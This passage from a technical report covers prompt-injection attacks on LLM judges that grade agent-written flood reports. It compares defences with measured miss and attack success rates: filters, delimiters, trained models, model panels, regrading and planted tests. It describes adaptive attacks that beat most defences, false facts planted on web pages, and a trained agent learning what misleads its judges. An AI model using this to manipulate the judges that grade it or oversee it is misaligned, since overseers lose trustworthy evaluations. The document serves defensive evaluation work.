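A grant applicant controls the whole application, so it is reasonable to count a suspected injection against them. In a flood report, however, the second-stage agent may have copied the suspect text from a web page. If the operator deducted points for it, an outsider could add instruction-like text to a page and lower the score of any report that cites that page. The operator should therefore record the suspicion separately and deduct points only if the trajectory shows that the agent wrote the text itself.

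Bicakci proposes this design without measuring its effect, and accepts that no set of rules can cover every way of hiding text. Stripping also leaves visible text in place, so the sea-wall contractor's paragraph stays if it is in ordinary type.

### Screening for instructions

Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters in their experiment with five judges. The first flags text that a small language model predicts unusually well or badly, the second searches for stock phrases, and the third is a classifier trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter missed.

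| Filter | Direct command | Text tuned by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| Stock phrases | 32.1% | 63.7% |
| Classifier | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| All three | 18.5% | 42.1% |

The filters tend to miss the same texts. If their misses were independent, all three together would miss only about 6% of direct commands (0.453 × 0.321 × 0.398) and 25% of tuned texts. Al Masoud and colleagues cover another study, in which three detectors missed 40% to 100% of the texts from one optimised attack.

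A text that passes the filters doesn't always manipulate the judge. Without filters, tuned text manipulated GPT-4 in 45.7% of cases. If that rate also applied to the 42.1% of texts that get past all three filters, about 19% of attacks would succeed. Maloyan's thesis lists the shares that the filters missed as attack success rates, which makes the filters look worse than they are.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on 13 collections of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents. The fixed attack combined several known techniques. In the adaptive attack, another model rewrote the injected text according to how the defence had responded. On one collection of questions, the researchers also injected false information instead of an instruction. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model did its job when nobody attacked it.

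| Defence | Task score without attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% | 81% |
| PISanitizer (removes passages) | 0.74 | 4% | 86% | 67% |
| DataFilter (removes passages) | 0.63 | 22% | 58% | 78% |
| PromptArmor (removes passages) | 0.74 | 58% | 92% | 82% |
| DataSentinel (rejects the input) | 0.55 | 12% | 45% | 44% |
| PromptGuard (rejects the input) | 0.66 | 25% | 92% | 74% |
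| PIGuard (rejects the input) | 0.72 | 22% | 79% | 81% |
| Attention Tracker (rejects the input) | 0.15 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| SecAlign++ (trained model) | 0.58 | 7% | 21% | 58% |

PISanitizer, from the same research group, stopped nearly all fixed attacks without lowering the task score, but it stopped few adaptive ones. Attention Tracker blocked almost everything, including most honest material. Most of the filters did little against false information, because it may contain no instructions to detect. The main tests used a small model, Qwen3-4B, so a stronger judge might resist more of the attacks that get through.

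Results for the same filter can differ between studies. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected passages, stopped few attacks in Geng and colleagues' tests. But Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance*, found that it removed most of the effect of injected commands on two judges that rated search results. They also found that injected text can inflate a judge's scores in many languages, so blocking a list of phrases in one language is not enough. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested deletion against 17 kinds of injected text on six models. Deletion made the models follow the injected text less often and kept most of the legitimate text.

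### Letting code decide first

Injected text can't change the rules that ordinary code applies. For the flood report, code can check whether cited pages exist, whether percentages follow from their figures, and whether the report is long enough. Suppose code can check eight of the twenty criteria. A report must meet sixteen to pass but meets only fourteen, and code checks three of the six it fails. Injected text would then have to get the judge to reverse two of the other three failures, rather than any two of the six.

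The program should enter the verdicts of deterministic checks directly into the score. If it puts them in the packet for the judge to copy, the report being graded could include a false result, which the judge might copy instead. Deterministic checks take time to write but almost no compute to run. They test only what someone has defined exactly, so a check that a cited page exists can't show that the page supports the claim.

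### Marking where the report begins and ends

The operator can enclose the report in special markers and tell the judge to treat everything between them as material to grade. The operator can also repeat the criterion after the report, so that the judge reads the operator's words last. Both methods take almost no extra effort or compute. *PARSE* (2026) notes that markers help against obvious instructions but don't help the model detect injected text that resembles the surrounding document, as the contractor's paragraph about its own sea wall would.

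*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods, markers and the repeated instruction, on agents with tools. Known attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, but attacks that an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded in more than 95%. In a competition, over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks against markers and 178 against the repeated instruction.

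Given these results, an operator should not rely on markers, but they are still worth including because they are free and may stop the clumsiest attempts. In research covered by Al Masoud and colleagues, changing the prompt template changed judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an operator should also compare several templates under attack.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

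Developers can train a model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the operator's task. SecAlign++ was trained this way. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, the adaptive attack succeeded against it 21% of the time, the lowest rate for any defence that left the model useful. But its task score without an attack was 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model.

A similar loss in a judge could do more harm than the attacks that the training prevents. If it raised the judge's error rate from 5% to 8%, 200,000 verdicts would contain 6,000 more errors. The operator should therefore test a trained judge on honest reports as well as manipulated ones.

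Commercial models with some protection against prompt injection vary widely in how well they resist it. When Geng and colleagues had models answer questions about a passage, GPT-5 carried out the injected task in 70% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. Both models date from 2025, and some newer ones resisted plain injected commands much better when reviewing papers. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, including three trained ones, withstood adaptive attacks.

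### Limiting what the judge can say and do

A fixed answer format limits how an injected text can affect the judge's output. The judge could first quote a passage and give its location, then answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". A program would reject any other answer and check that the quotation appears at that location. For the truth criterion, the program could also require the quotation to come from the city's accounts, so that the report can't be used as evidence for its own claims.

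Requiring the judge to support its verdict with quotations from the report makes it harder for injected text to change the judge's stated reasons or to reach another model through them. It also lets a person check a verdict without rereading the whole report. However, a manipulated judge can quote a real sentence that doesn't support its verdict, and no quotation can prove that something is missing from the report. Requiring citations reduced false complaints in tests by Kumar and colleagues, but those tests didn't include attempts to manipulate the judge.

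A judge that only reads a packet needs no tools, while one that checks facts can have read-only access to saved copies of the cited pages and the city's accounts. Each call should start fresh, so that text in one report can't affect the grading of the next.

In Maloyan's tests of agents with tools, controls that included a list of permitted tool calls reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% over 847 scenarios. Checking each tool call took less than 0.1 milliseconds. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the list, and Maloyan created both the controls and the benchmark. Such a list can't protect the judge's verdict, because the judge must be allowed to give one.

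### Panels of different models

Maloyan and Namiot also measured how often attacks succeeded against panels of judges.

| Panel | Direct command | Text tuned by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Three models, mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| Five models, mixed | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4% | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports that tuned text manipulated Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, in 73.8% of cases, and that panels of five to seven models lower this rate by 47 to 55 points. The improvement is smaller compared with Claude 3 Opus, which was manipulated in 42.9% of cases when judging alone, about 24 points more than a panel of seven. A mixed panel of three is hardly better than Claude alone against a direct command, which succeeds in 29.3% of cases against the panel and 29.8% against Claude. An operator who already has a resistant judge would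 need a larger panel to benefit much.

The voting rule may explain part of the improvement. The panels gave a verdict only if at least 60% of their members agreed. A panel of five therefore needs three votes, but a panel of seven needs five, because four out of seven is only 57%. An attack on seven judges has to persuade five of them. If each judge independently had a 50% chance of following the text, at least four of the seven would follow it half the time, but five or more would only 23% of the time. The stricter rule also leaves more honest reports without a verdict, and someone has to decide what happens to them.

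The panel results are also hard to reproduce. Only five judges are named, so at least two places on the panel of seven went to other models or to duplicates. Only two of the five share an architecture, so the third member of the same-architecture panel is also unidentified.

A panel of seven needs about seven times as much computing as one judge, although Maloyan measured only about 8% more waiting time when the judges run at the same time. The panel also protects less when its judges share errors, because voting can't correct them. For example, a false claim that auditors have confirmed the cost of the sea wall may mislead all seven.

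### Grading again without a suspect passage

If the screen flags a passage, the operator can remove it and grade the report again. Suppose the contractor's paragraph discusses only the sea wall, but removing the paragraph changes the verdict on another city's funding from "met" to "unmet". That is good evidence that the paragraph influenced the judge improperly, provided the verdict stays "met" when the judge grades the original report again.

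A verdict can also change for a legitimate reason. If the paragraph contains the only source for the wall's cost, the report should fail the sourcing criterion without it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the paragraph was relevant to the criterion, and the judge must receive the shortened report only as a test.

Grading 10,000 reports once on twenty criteria takes 200,000 calls, and grading 300 flagged reports again adds 6,000, or 3%. But this doesn't help with passages the screen missed. The operator could instead remove each paragraph in turn and grade the report again each time, which takes 1,200 calls for a report with sixty paragraphs. That is too many calls to make for every report, but possible for a few important ones.

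### Planted tests and human review

An operator can mix reports with known faults among the normal ones and check whether the judge passes them. Some should contain harmless test text that tries to influence the verdict, while matching copies should contain neutral text of the same length. If the judge passes more of the reports with the test text, it is open to manipulation. Planted reports also offer a quick way to check whether a new version of the judge is less resistant.

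A judge that resists all 100 test texts may still follow others. If it had a 3% chance of following each test text, it would resist all 100 about 5% of the time. Passing the test therefore can't rule out failure rates much below 3%, and it is weak evidence about kinds of text the operator didn't include.

Human review of a random sample measures the judge's ordinary error rate well but is poor at finding rare manipulation. If 50 of 10,000 flood reports passed because of injected text, a random sample of 200 would contain one of them on average, and none 37% of the time. Reviewers should therefore also read reports that the screen flagged, that the panel disagreed on, or whose scores changed sharply when the judge graded them again. They should also investigate any sudden rise in one agent's average score.

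Reviewers need the original file as well as the stripped text, or they won't see what the program removed. In Bicakci's design, the human panel also records each disagreement with the model's scores, and the agency uses those records to check the model. People can still believe false evidence, so a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell what the sea wall cost any better than the judge can.

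### Why the test attacker must know the defence

A fixed set of test attacks mostly shows whether a defence recognises known attacks. Developers can improve their results on such a set without making the defence much harder to get around. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve. Computer security has long followed the rule that a system should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works.

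Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and many attempts, but not everyone who might target the flood pipeline has both. The contractor publishes a page and probably never sees a verdict, so results for fixed attacks may be a fair guide to the risk from the contractor. A company that enters its agent in a public ranking sees a score after each entry and can adjust. An agent in training receives a score for every answer, so results for adaptive attacks are more relevant to it.

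Limiting feedback is therefore a defence. The operator can cap the number of entries, delay the scores and publish only totals. Bicakci also proposes keeping the model and rubric secret from applicants. Secrecy slows an attacker down, but it shouldn't be the main protection, because text tuned on one judge often works on another.

The operator can give a test team the filters, the prompt and the rubric, then record how often the team manipulates the judge successfully after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Code should count the successes where possible. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) found that model graders often mistook legitimate one-word answers for signs of an attack, which inflated the attack success rate. A model grader might also be vulnerable to the injected text it reads. The study still used a model to grade longer outputs, and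 people checked 100 of its decisions, with a kappa of 0.92.

### Honest reports about prompt injection

Screening catches real attempts, including the one in the Brazilian court filing. But a phrase filter can't distinguish an attempt from a computer security report that quotes an injected instruction to explain how it works, so it can also flag the report.

Filters also damage honest text on other subjects. Vo and colleagues noticed that PromptArmor sometimes removed or altered legitimate passages when there was no clear injection. *PARSE* similarly criticises defences that paraphrase everything, because they also rewrite legitimate statements of authority. In the flood report, a paraphrase could weaken a legal requirement for the height of a wall, and the judge would then grade the altered text instead of the agent's.

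Long documents can make false alarms much more common. In Geng and colleagues' tests without an attack, DataSentinel lowered the task score from 1.00 to 0.99 on short questions from one collection, but from 1.00 to 0.08 when the model had to find a passage in a long text. A filter that works on short messages may therefore reject most research reports.

Even a good filter raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reports contain injected text, and the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It flags 18 manipulated reports and about 200 clean ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

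A flagged report should get another check instead of a lower score. Quotation marks alone don't make a passage safe, because a judge might follow a quoted instruction. The operator can replace the quotation with a short neutral description and grade the report again. If the verdicts stay the same, the report keeps its score. A person should grade any criterion that requires the exact quotation.

### A defended flood pipeline

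The table combines these measures for the flood pipeline.

| Point in the pipeline | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Save the original, strip hidden text and record suspicious passages | Visible instructions in unfamiliar wording, and false facts |
| Notes and report | Screen again and keep the source of every claim | False facts that the agents have paraphrased |
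| Packet | Mark untrusted text, include only what the criterion needs, and check the files again before use | Injected text in a passage that the judge needs |
| Eight exact criteria | Code decides | Claims that meet the formal test but are false |
| Twelve other criteria | Five different models without general tools, each answering in a fixed form | Text that misleads most of the panel |
| Truth criterion | Read-only access to the saved pages and the city's accounts | Errors in the accounts |
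| Finished verdicts | Grade flagged reports again, plant tests, and have people review samples and large score changes | Rare manipulation that leaves no unusual pattern |

Running five judges on twelve criteria takes sixty calls per report, or 600,000 for 10,000 reports. Three votes on all twenty criteria would take the same number of calls, because code now checks the other eight criteria in the five-judge setup. The price may still be higher, depending on which five models the operator uses and how often the truth criterion requires further checks.

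If the contractor hides its paragraph, the first program removes it. If the paragraph is visible and contains a plain instruction, the screen may flag it, and most of the panel may ignore the instruction anyway. If the paragraph instead falsely claims that auditors confirmed a cost of €560 million, the screen may find nothing to flag. The judges can still find the correct €480 million in the city's accounts and fail the report on the truth criterion. If the accounts are missing, the judges should answer "cannot assess" and leave the decision to a person.

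The pipeline can still accept a false claim that no independent source contradicts, especially if the same company has placed it on several pages. A second-stage agent trained on these verdicts could also learn what misleads all five judges, so the operator should keep a separate panel that never supplies rewards. An employee who can change the rubric can alter scores without misleading a judge. Bicakci's signed records would show which rubric and model produced a score, but not whether the rubric was fair.

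An outsider could also cause delays by filling a popular page with text that resembles instructions, because the defences would send every report citing it to a reviewer. At twelve minutes a verdict, grading a hundred such reports on all twenty criteria would take a reviewer 400 hours. The operator can avoid most of this work by having the reviewer check the flagged passage once and apply the decision to every report that contains it.
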